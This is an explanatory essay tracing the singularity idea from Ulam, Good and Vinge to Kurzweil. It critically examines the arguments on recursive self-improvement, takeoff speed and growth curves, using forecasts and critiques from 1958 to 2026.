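# The singularity in Silicon Valley: where the idea came from and whether the arguments for it are sound

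## What the singularity claim says

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which machines more intelligent than people drive technological change so fast that no one can foresee its course. Most versions of the forecast rely on artificial intelligence. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, the argument goes, they will help build better AI systems, which will be better researchers in turn, and the best machines will soon be far more intelligent than the smartest people. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers discussed the idea decades before any machine could hold a conversation, and critics have long compared it to a religion. By 2026 Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, was publishing figures on how much of its own programming and research its models did.

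### Three claims in one

People usually present the singularity as one story, but it contains three claims. The research claim is that AI will do AI research, which means writing the code, running the experiments and deciding which experiments are worth running, the hardest part so far. The takeoff claim is that this loop of AI building better AI will quickly produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. The impact claim is that superintelligence will then quickly transform the world outside the laboratory.

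The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an explosion of intelligence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses growth models to show why it might not. Suppose AI has replaced every researcher at a company, and each improvement makes the AI researchers 1.5 times as productive but makes the next improvement twice as hard to find. If the first improvement took three months, the second takes four and the third more than five. Progress slows because of what economists call diminishing returns. A bottleneck can have the same effect. If every new idea needs a test on scarce chips, cleverer researchers still have to wait for the chips.

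The step from takeoff to impact can fail as well. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making a training algorithm more efficient, from the broad abilities that the economy pays for. A computer can easily check whether an algorithm is faster, so AI might improve quickly at that kind of task and much more slowly at work whose quality is hard to score. Even AI with broad abilities would face delays that have nothing to do with intelligence. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark point out in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that learning what a drug does over decades of use takes decades, and that a constitution fixes the date of an election no matter how capable AI becomes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, is much bolder, claiming that AI able to meaningfully substitute for human research labour would probably compress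 decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. Both views could be right about different things, since a new proof or program can spread in a day, while a long-term drug study still takes years.

Someone who rejects the takeoff claim can still expect AI to bring major changes. Favaro and Clark expect them even if AI stopped improving at its mid-2026 level. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) notes that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

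### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, though definitions differ substantially. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter counts anything at or above general human-level intelligence as AGI, which would make superintelligence one kind of AGI. Ord describes a common feeling among researchers that AGI requires roughly human performance on most tests of ability. He also cites a dissenter, François Chollet, who defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. A machine could pass many tests after enormous training and still do badly by Chollet's standard.

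"Superintelligence" now has a second, unrelated use. In September 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they used to write "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people set. That definition seems to include spam filters, so an American official who announces progress in Super Intelligence may be describing work that has nothing to do with the singularity.

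Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI, however strong or weak the feedback. Ord uses the term this broadly, including cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon taper off. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system designing and developing its own successor with no human help, and Favaro and Clark write of that stage, "We are not there yet." So in 2026 recursive self-improvement was already under way in Ord's sense but had not begun in Anthropic's.

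An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating for a sustained period. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for a much stronger condition, in which capability goes to infinity in a finite time, and call the weaker one self-sustaining acceleration. To meet the weaker condition, progress must speed up without any growth in outside inputs, such as researchers or compute (the computing power for training AI models, running them and testing ideas). Estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect put the annual growth of these inputs at about 3.3-fold for AI chips and two- to threefold for staff at leading AI companies. With inputs growing this fast, one would expect rapid progress even if AI contributed nothing to its own improvement.

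Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A rapid takeoff lasts months to a few years. It might happen inside one company or across the whole world economy. In principle it doesn't require an intelligence explosion, because people could make the same progress through ordinary research.

### What people mean by "singularity"

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the word "singularity", among them a change in how life or society organises itself and the moment when technological progress stops speeding up and begins to slow. Sandberg thought three groups of meanings mattered most, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on AI since the 1990s, divided them in nearly the same way in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Some writers, of whom the inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best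 known, mean that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so each decade brings more change than the last. Vernor Vinge, the novelist and computer scientist who gave the word its current use, meant that people cannot predict what minds greater than their own will do, much as nobody outside a black hole can see past its edge. Others mean Good's intelligence explosion.

These ideas support one another in their mild forms, but Yudkowsky observed that their strong forms contradict one another. Someone who extends a smooth curve of computing power to 2099 is predicting in detail a world full of superhuman minds, which nobody can do on the strong unpredictability view. They are also assuming that the curve keeps its old pace after machines take over the research, which a believer in the intelligence explosion would deny.

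Evidence for the singularity in one sense is therefore not necessarily evidence for it in another. Fifty years of steadily cheaper computing is good evidence of accelerating change, but little evidence that an AI system can find improvements to itself faster than they become harder to find. A run of surprises in AI would show that experts forecast badly, which fits the unpredictability view, but slow progress can surprise experts too.

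Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concluded that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of the century combines acceleration, a sharp break in human history, and superintelligence. This fits most of the literature, but Sandberg's survey describes an exception, in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from far below the human level. People are poor at telling one very stupid machine from another, so they notice little for decades. Then the machines cross the narrow band between a dull person and a brilliant one, and the change seems sudden. This case has a break and superintelligence but no acceleration. Eden also warns that "singularity" covers two opposite hopes and fears, one about AI overtaking people and the other about people enhancing their own minds with technology. The arguments about Silicon Valley's forecasts mostly concern the first.

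### Four shapes of growth

Much of the dispute is about the shape of the growth curve. Linear growth adds the same amount each period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each period, so its doubling time is constant. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so fast that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. S-shaped growth starts out like exponential growth, then flattens as it nears a ceiling.

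The table shows four quantities that start at 1. The linear one gains 1 every year. The exponential one doubles every year. The hyperbolic one takes a year to double the first time, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The S-shaped one starts at almost the same pace as the exponential, but its percentage growth rate falls as it nears a ceiling of 100, in proportion to the room left.

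| Months | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 18 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 21 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 24 | 3 | 4 | infinite, on paper | 3.9 |
| 60 | 6 | 32 | – | 24 |
| 120 | 11 | 1,024 | – | 91 |

After a year all four stand at about 2, so no one could tell them apart from measurements taken only at the start and at month twelve. The exponential and the S-curve are still hard to separate after two years, especially with rough measurements. Favaro and Clark concede that the exponential trends in Anthropic's own charts may turn out to be S-curves.

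The hyperbolic column reaches infinity because its doubling times add up to a finite sum. Twelve months plus six plus three plus one and a half, and so on, comes to 24 months. The formula is 24 ÷ (24 − t), where t is the number of months gone by, and at t = 24 it divides by zero. A curve that becomes infinite at a definite date has a singularity in the mathematical sense. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff applied the same arithmetic to AI in 1985. If computing speed doubles every two years and computers take over the research, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

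Hardly anyone believes that intelligence or computing power would actually do this. In the table's example, the tenth doubling would take about 17 hours and the twentieth about one minute, and in that minute people or machines would have to think of an improvement, test it and put it to use. Running experiments and building factories take time, and a finite amount of matter can do only a finite amount of computing. Hutter thinks the laws of physics will probably rule out a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. Sandberg says that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible, and Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field expects it.

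Ord's paper includes an odd exception that depends on the choice of measure. If a machine stops making mistakes of some kind altogether, its average time between mistakes becomes infinite, but this means only that its score has reached 100 percent.

Part of the forecast could still be right even though the infinity is impossible, which critics sometimes treat as a refutation of the whole. Bacteria in a dish cannot grow exponentially for ever either, yet an exponential describes their first hours of growth very well. Hyperbolic growth that broke down after ten doublings would still have multiplied the quantity a thousandfold in under two years. The question is how far growth would follow the curve before something stopped it, and that cannot be worked out from the formula alone.

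A shrinking doubling time also doesn't prove that growth will become infinite at a finite date. If the doublings take 12 months, then 6, then 4, then 3, with the nth doubling taking 12/n months, growth keeps accelerating. But the total time increases without limit as the doublings continue, so the curve never reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that a whole family of curves has this property and grows faster than any exponential. Predicting a date for the singularity from a year or two of accelerating AI progress therefore requires assuming a particular formula for that growth.

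Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the measure. Chess programs have improved in roughly a straight line on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, and Ord points out that the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

### Hyped claims and false claims

To call a claim hype is to accuse the person making it of more confidence than the evidence allows, which is different from saying the claim is false. A geologist who announces on thin evidence that a volcano will erupt this year has overclaimed, even if it erupts in November. Another geologist who gives the eruption a one-in-five chance, on good grounds, has not hyped anything, even though the volcano will probably stay quiet. The outcome shows whether a prediction was true, but judging whether it was hype requires comparing what the person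 said with what they had reason to believe at the time.

In an interview recorded in July 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible, and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. Several of the mistakes he lists concern confidence or wording: people repeat a forecaster's single best guess without the error bars, forecast what could happen as if it were what will happen, and use the same words for very different events. Someone could correct all of these mistakes without changing the underlying forecast.

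Ridiculing the idea answers neither question. Eden complains that critics have attacked film plots about malevolent robots and attributed them to writers who had taken care to reject such stories. The joke "rapture of the nerds" doesn't identify a false premise, though it may accurately describe the mood of some believers. Admirers make the opposite mistake just as often, accepting a predicted date because someone famous endorses it or because a series of products has been impressive.

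The forecasts and arguments from Vinge's 1993 paper onwards differ too much for a single verdict. Each has to be judged on its assumptions, what follows from them, and how well it has held up since.

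## How Vernor Vinge took the singularity from fiction to a NASA conference

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to his friend John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology kept accelerating and changing human life, and seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. That sentence, paraphrased from memory, is the only record of the conversation, and it gives no date or mechanism. Vinge (1993) quotes it, but thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind, while Vinge himself saw the creation of minds greater than human as the essence of the singularity.

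Alan Turing came closer to Vinge's meaning in 1951. Muehlhauser (2012) notes in *AI Risk & Opportunity* that Turing expected thinking machines to soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and eventually take control. I. J. Good then gave a reason why machines might surpass humans quickly.

### Good's argument of 1965

Good's paper, as reproduced on the website organism.earth, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. His argument has four steps.

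1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The first three steps are fairly sound. If people designed the first such machine, a better designer ought to be able to improve on it, and the improved machine ought to be able to do the same. But these steps don't determine how much better each machine is or how long it takes to build.

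Suppose the first machine scores 100 on an ability scale, the second 110, the third 115 and the fourth 117.5, with each gain half the one before. Every machine is better than its designer, but none reaches 120. Or suppose each machine is ten percent better than the last but takes ten years to design, test and build. Improvement would never stop, but it would be too slow to call an explosion. To get from step three to step four, Good needed the gains not to shrink too quickly and the generations not to take too long. He defends neither assumption in the famous passage, and the philosopher David Chalmers later had to state premises of this kind explicitly when he restated the argument formally.

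A smaller gap in step three is its assumption that people arrived at the first machine through skill in design. If they found it largely by trial and error, a smarter designer might still need about as many trials.

Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong, but that doesn't weaken his argument, which is about what would happen once such a machine existed.

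Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model fills the gap in Good's argument by assuming that each doubling of computing speed requires the same amount of research and doubles the speed of the researchers. Each doubling therefore takes half as long as the one before, so if the first took two years, the whole series would take four. This result depends on how fast research gets harder. If each doubling needed one and a half times as much research as the last, the times would be 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, for a total of eight years. If each needed twice as much, every doubling would take two years, which is exponential growth. If each needed three times as much, progress would slow down.

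Solomonoff (1985) was much less definite about when the process would start. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* sets out a chain of milestones, beginning with a general theory of problem solving, which he expected between 1986 and 2035. He expected machines that improve themselves to follow five to ten years later. Adding up the ranges puts AGI between about 2022 and 2076.

### A problem for novelists

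Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote "hard" science fiction, which tries to stay consistent with known science. He thought writers in this genre were the first to have trouble imagining the future because they had to say specifically what technology would do. They had once been able to set their grandest inventions millions of years ahead, but more careful extrapolation kept leading them to machines smarter than any character they could write, and to the conclusion that such machines would arrive soon. Vinge described this as "an opaque wall across the future". Galactic empires had once seemed to require beings more advanced than humans, and now even empires within the solar system seemed to require them.

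Vinge's own stories approach the singularity in several ways. "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee whose brain is linked to a computer. In the novella *True Names* (1981), hackers briefly become much more than human by absorbing the capacity of a worldwide network. *The Peace War* (1984) introduces force fields inside which time stops. In its sequel, *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), people who used the fields to skip into the far future find that the rest of humanity vanished while they were inside. They can only argue about whether it died or became something else, so the singularity is central to the novel but never shown. Vinge later invented a galaxy where the laws of nature vary from place to place and prevent superhuman minds in the region that includes Earth. He said this gave him somewhere to play with the possibilities.

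In January 1983, Vinge presented the idea in a one-page article for the magazine *Omni*. According to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *technological singularity*, he compared the transition that would follow the creation of greater intelligences to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He took the metaphor from physics, where a singularity is a place where a simple, smooth model stops working, and did not mean that anything would become infinite.

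Novelists cannot write dialogue for a mind much better than their own, which is good evidence that superhuman minds would be hard to predict. It isn't evidence that such minds are coming, or when, so Vinge needed another argument for that, which he gave ten years later.

### The 1993 paper

A volunteer group of scientists and engineers at NASA's Lewis Research Center organised Vision-21, a symposium held in Westlake, Ohio, on 30 and 31 March 1993. NASA's catalogue entry, *Vision 21*, gives the subject as the technologies people will need in space over the next thousand years. NASA's proceedings, *Vision-21* (1993), include a proposal to survey the Milky Way and a design for a universal building material made of tiny robots. The organisers wanted speculation, so NASA's name on the cover does not mean the agency endorsed anyone's forecast. Vinge's forecast covered the next thirty years.

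Vinge begins his abstract, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence," and adds that the human era will end shortly after. He gives four ways superhuman intelligence could arise. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. People might become so closely connected to computers that the users themselves count as superhuman. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human brain.

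Vinge called the route through networks and interfaces intelligence amplification. He thought it was very likely much easier than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He wanted chess tournaments to admit human-computer teams. He thought the internet was advancing fastest of all the projects he listed and might bring on the singularity first.

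The first three routes depend largely on computer hardware, which had improved at a remarkably steady pace for decades. "Based largely on this trend", Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for thirty years, always putting the date equally far in the future. Vinge therefore gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

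The argument for these dates depends on how much computing a single neuron does, which nobody knew. Vinge reports a workshop in August 1992 at which researchers discussed how far computers were from matching the brain's raw power. A minority thought the largest machines were within a factor of a thousand. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, the first gap closes after about ten doublings, in 2007, and the second after about 33, around 2042.

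Most of the participants expected computers to match the brain's power in ten to forty years, so between about 2002 and 2032. Vinge's window for superhuman intelligence is almost the same. But he also wrote that the software would be tricky, with many false starts, and that self-aware machines would probably come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain. If so, the hardware trend suggests an earliest date but is almost no help in estimating a latest one. Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose estimates Vinge was using, spoke at the same symposium, and the notes from his workshop put the arrival of machines more intelligent than people between 2030 and 2050.

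Vinge used an analogy to argue that change would follow quickly. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection works, while people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials faster still would, he argued, open a gap as wide as the one between people and animals. He thought the event that set this off would probably surprise even the researchers, and he wrote of the Post-Human era as beginning a month or two later, or a day or two. The analogy gives a reason to expect acceleration, but not to expect the change to take days rather than decades, because experiments in the outside world would still take time.

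Vinge was also sure that nobody could stop the singularity. He argued that any advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else develops it first. The bans he mentions come from novels. Competition is a serious obstacle to any ban, but states have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, which also confer an advantage, so his claim that "if it can happen, it will" is too strong.

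Vinge described what we would see if the singularity never came, which many later forecasters have not done. He wrote that if thinking needs something computers lack, or if neurons are as powerful as a minority of researchers suspected, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Machines would be very powerful, but none would ever wake up. People would probably call it a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. Marc Millis, an engineer from the organising group, had introduced the symposium with a chart of the same pattern, in which every technology eventually reaches its physical limits and further progress needs a new one.

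At the closing panel, the moderator, Geoffrey Landis, asked how an intelligent being could design an algorithm more intelligent than itself, a question that directly concerns Good's third step. Vinge answered that the word "design" might have to be weakened. Developers of the largest systems were already letting their tools generate partial solutions, keeping what worked and doing more of it. He said the people who made a thinking machine this way would not understand it, but that parents don't fully understand their children either.

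### The objections of 1998

Five years later the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to each, and the argument continued for two weeks on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology.

Hanson himself disputed how fast progress would speed up. He argued that computers had made engineers much more productive for decades, but chips had not improved any faster as a result, because the design problems had become harder too. He also argued that a one-time gain in intelligence cuts the cost of some kinds of work, so it should produce one jump in output, with no lasting increase in the growth rate. On the mailing list, Hanson read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster. He objected that economic growth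 had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years in which brains got no faster, and had changed little in a century when computers got enormously faster.

Supporters replied that computers had so far contributed only a tiny share of the world's thinking, so their effect might not show until they contributed most of it. That could be true, but then the historical record can't support the fast forecast either. Vinge himself again relied on the comparison with evolution, which he called plausible but did not try to quantify. Hanson finally gave up, complaining that Vinge had dramatic opinions about timing and was unwilling to defend them.

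Max More, a philosopher and a leading Extropian, doubted the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. He argued that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not used it to make themselves much smarter. He accepted that a machine could think faster than a person, but said it would still have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slower organisations. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". His point about waiting still holds, but his comparison with cognitive scientists is weaker than it looks, because nobody can copy a scientist a million times or edit a scientist's brain like a program.

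Vinge answered with a different argument against his own view. He suggested that people might never reach even human-level AI, because of what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In Vinge's counterpoint, the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware. Each doubling of computing power would then add the same amount to what software can do, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only straight-line progress in software. Vinge said he had no measure of software's effectiveness and wasn't asserting the rule as true. But in *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) listed his bets as of September 1998 and ranked no singularity at all second, after a very fast takeoff, because people might never learn to manage such complex software.

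The most common complaint was about the opaque wall, the idea that the future beyond the singularity is unknowable. Hanson argued that goldfish can't understand people because they can't think abstractly, whereas people can, and so could understand a greater mind at least in outline. The philosopher Nick Bostrom added that if the future were unknowable, there would be no point in trying to make it go well. He thought one could predict a good deal about it from the values of whoever built the first superintelligence. The physicist Michael Nielsen noted that physics and the mathematics of computation limit any mind, however clever.

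Vinge wrote here that his intuition still favoured the strong version, but that he increasingly found a "more level-headed view" plausible. In this view, the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, but supported by extraordinarily good intuition. He reduced his position to two claims: superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for "another few years", and the progress it brought would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. These claims are much easier to defend than the 1993 abstract, and much less alarming. When Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the singularity was both good and practically inevitable, Vinge admitted that he wanted to agree, but warned that the same combination of beliefs had driven many successful ideologies, whether or not they were true.

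### The forecast in December 2026

Vinge's thirty years ended in March 2023. By December 2026, AI systems had overtaken most experts in large parts of mathematics and programming, but no machine had surpassed people across the whole range of intellectual work, and the human era had not ended. However, he promised only "the technological means" in his abstract, so if someone builds a superintelligence in 2029 with methods known in 2023, a defender could still call the thirty-year prediction correct. His window of 2005 to 2030 is the better test. He was right that superintelligence would not arrive before 2005, and the window has four years left.

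Vinge's predictions were most accurate about the kind of technology. In 1998 he said he would bet against the singularity if the most powerful systems still came from conventional, deterministic software engineering, and on it if builders turned to unpredictable methods closer to biology. He guessed that within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be easiest to describe in animal terms. The timing was a little early, but today's leading models fit the description well. Their developers don't write out the rules for the models' behaviour. They train networks with billions of adjustable numbers, then run experiments to find out what the result can do, much as Vinge told the panel in 1993. Computing power also didn't level off, as it would have had to for the evidence to count against him. Processor clock speeds stalled in the mid-2000s, mainly because of heat, but chipmakers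 kept adding computing power by running more operations in parallel.

His ranking of the routes has held up less well. The internet did not become intelligent, and brain implants remain medical devices for a small number of patients. Tournaments for human-computer chess teams, which he had hoped for, began in 1998, but the programs later became so strong that a human partner added little. AI, which he had thought the harder route, has advanced the most. The internet helped in a way he hadn't listed, by supplying the human writing that AI models learned from.

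Several of his other signs are hard to judge. He expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, and it has, with AI now writing software and doing parts of AI research. He also expected "true technological unemployment", which he later defined as persistent unemployment rather than jobs moving to new sectors. Losses in particular occupations don't meet that standard. He predicted that ideas would spread ever faster, which was a fair guess in 1993, but his only measure was his own impression that the delay had fallen from decades to about eighteen months.

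Vinge's central term, superhuman intelligence, is also his vaguest. He remarked that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test of 1993. By that standard, superhuman intelligence existed before he gave his talk. At the other extreme, he described "strong superhumanity", a mind different in kind from a faster human one, but admitted that it was hard to say precisely what this would be like. Good's definition is stricter and easier to apply, because it requires a machine to far surpass every person at every intellectual activity, and no machine of 2026 does. Until one does, nobody can test Vinge's claim about how quickly other changes would follow.

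## Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the Singularity Summits

Vinge took his dates largely from the steady improvement of computer hardware, but he said little about why it should continue. Ray Kurzweil built his forecast on an answer to that question. Kurzweil is an American inventor with dozens of patents, including ones for text-recognition software, electronic synthesizers and devices for blind people. He predicts that by 2029 AI will be able to do everything a person can, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. He calls the second event the Singularity.

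### The law and its arithmetic

Kurzweil argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that every evolutionary process speeds up because each stage provides better tools for producing the next. He treated technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He claimed that any single method of computing follows an S-curve and eventually reaches its limits, but then a new method takes over, so computing as a whole keeps growing exponentially. He expanded the essay into a bestselling book, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

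Kurzweil's best evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy after adjusting for inflation. The machines used five technologies in turn, from electromechanical counters to integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Because the growth rate was itself rising, he called this double exponential growth.

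Kurzweil also gave a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing speed a dollar buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth. To get the faster growth in his chart, he added total spending on computers, which he assumed to be growing exponentially as well. (The solution he printed has the square of time in the exponent, which isn't a double exponential, but his assumptions do imply one.)

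The model supports much less than people usually take from it. In the model, using better computers to build better computers produces only a constant doubling time. All the acceleration comes from people spending more money every year, so the model contains no intelligence explosion. It also leaves out human engineers, who did nearly all the work. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of his 2025 book on Silicon Valley's ideas about the future, the astrophysicist Adam Becker cites economists at Stanford and MIT who measured the engineers' effort. Chipmakers kept the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end this took 18 times as much research as at the start. Research therefore had diminishing returns even in Kurzweil's favourite example.

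Becker also doubts that a new technology will always arrive in time to replace an exhausted one. The top speed of human travel rose as people moved from horses to steam trains, cars, aeroplanes and rockets. In 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles per hour, a record that still stood when Becker wrote. In computing, a new technology has replaced an exhausted one four times, which is a reason to expect a fifth replacement, but no law guarantees it.

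### Milestones chosen after the fact

To show that acceleration goes far beyond computing, Kurzweil charted milestones from the early universe to the internet, plotting how long ago each one happened against the time until the next. The gaps shrink from billions of years to decades. Anyone can produce such a pattern by choosing the right events, so he combined lists from fifteen sources.

The physicist Theodore Modis had compiled the data. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) wrote that he had looked for independent lists but had not fully succeeded. One of his fourteen lists came without dates, so he supplied them. Another consisted of his own guesses, and the other twelve lists had influenced both. One list came from an assignment a biology professor posted online for a class. Kurzweil's fifteenth source was an average of thirteen of the others.

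Becker also objects to the choice of events. The biological milestones mostly lead up to human beings, as if humans were the goal of evolution, and the technological ones leave out gunpowder, Newton's physics, the germ theory of disease and the railway. People know recent history in much more detail than ancient history, so the events they find memorable will cluster near their own time. A scholar making such a list in 1500 would probably have found progress accelerating towards 1500.

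In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run history with mathematical models, reanalysed Kurzweil's series of milestones and found that it follows a hyperbola rather than an exponential curve. He replaced each gap between milestones with its inverse, the number of milestones per year. The best fit was 2.054 ÷ (2029 − t), where t is the year. This formula gives about one milestone per thousand years around the year 29, one per century around 1829, and an infinite rate in 2029. Kurzweil's chart therefore contained a mathematical singularity that he had overlooked. A separate list compiled by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gave 2027, close to the date implied by a 1960 formula for world population.

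Korotayev's curve fits almost perfectly, with a correlation measure of 0.999 out of 1. But the formula only means that each milestone is roughly half as far from 2029 as the one before. Anyone who picks events about 16,000, 8,000, 4,000 and 2,000 years back, and so on, will get the same curve, and fading memory tends to space events this way. The curve will then reach infinity about as long after the last milestone as that milestone came after the one before it. Panov's list doesn't avoid this problem, because Panov was looking back from the same point in history. Korotayev doesn't expect infinite progress. He thinks the date more likely marks a turning point, after which the pace of change will slow.

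Modis also expects a slowdown. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he calculated that the exponential pattern required more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he counts three milestones that should have arrived by 2018 and says none did. Based on his own S-curve, he expects the next one around 2033. A believer could answer that the smartphone and the language model qualify. Nobody settled beforehand what would count as a milestone, so the argument can't be resolved.

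Kurzweil later gave up using the chart as a forecast. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he replied to the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who had pointed out that a similar chart drawn at any time would seem to put the singularity just ahead. Kurzweil agreed that nobody could validly extend a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, and wrote that the chart's only purpose was to show that acceleration had happened. His dates therefore depend on the price of computing for support.

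His most quoted claim, that the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, is also based on the milestones. He assumed that the rate doubles every decade. Counting each decade at its final rate gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. A smoothly rising rate gives about 14,800. But progress has no unit, so no one can check whether its rate doubled between 2000 and 2010.

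### Why an exponential has no special moment

Exponential growth is common and mathematically unremarkable. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account paying one percent a year, which grows exponentially and doubles about every 70 years. Its percentage growth is the same at every point, so the curve never reaches a stage where it takes off. Kurzweil wrote of a "knee" where the curve becomes explosive, but where the knee appears depends on the scale of the graph. When Modis plotted one exponential on four vertical scales, the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7.

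In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil conceded that an exponential curve looks the same at every point, but argued that its effects differ. When the computer network that preceded the internet grew from 10,000 machines to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. When the internet later grew from ten million to 80 million in the same length of time, it transformed society. He is right that a smooth trend can cross an important threshold. But to find the threshold, a forecaster needs to know how much computing each task requires, which can't be read off the growth curve. Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the Singularity depends on where he put the threshold. If computing power doubles every year, a threshold a thousand times lower would make the date ten years earlier.

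Felten went further and wrote that almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in a comment that human output has grown that way over the long run, even if not since 1950. Christiano agreed that growth must eventually slow, but thought most people would call it a singularity if the economy first reached growth of, say, 100 percent a year.

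Critics have predicted the end of exponential trends no more accurately than Kurzweil has extended them. In 2012 Modis argued from US oil production, world population and transistor counts that once an exponential trend starts to matter to society, it has at most about a fourteenfold increase left. He put the ceiling for internet use at 72 percent of Americans and not much above 67 percent of people in the European Union. Internet use is now above 90 percent in both places. He also expected transistors per chip to increase at most eightfold, at a time when a large Intel processor had about three billion. Ten years later Nvidia was selling a chip with 80 billion.

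### From cheap computing to intelligence

Kurzweil predicted a date for AI by comparing the trend in the price of computing with an estimate of the human brain's computing power. In 2001 he estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023, and enough to match ten billion brains around 2049.

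Kurzweil wasn't worried about errors in this estimate because, with computing power doubling every year, even a brain a thousand times more powerful would delay his forecast by only ten years. But Becker cites a 2008 study, co-authored by Nick Bostrom, which suggested that the brain might do ten million times more computing than even Kurzweil's upper bound, which would take another 23 doublings to reach.

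Kurzweil acknowledged that a computer as powerful as a brain would still need the right program, calling hardware "necessary but not sufficient". He thought the most promising way to get the software was to scan a brain and copy its design. He argued that scanners were also improving exponentially, and that by 2030 billions of tiny robots would be able to travel through the brain's capillaries and map it from inside.

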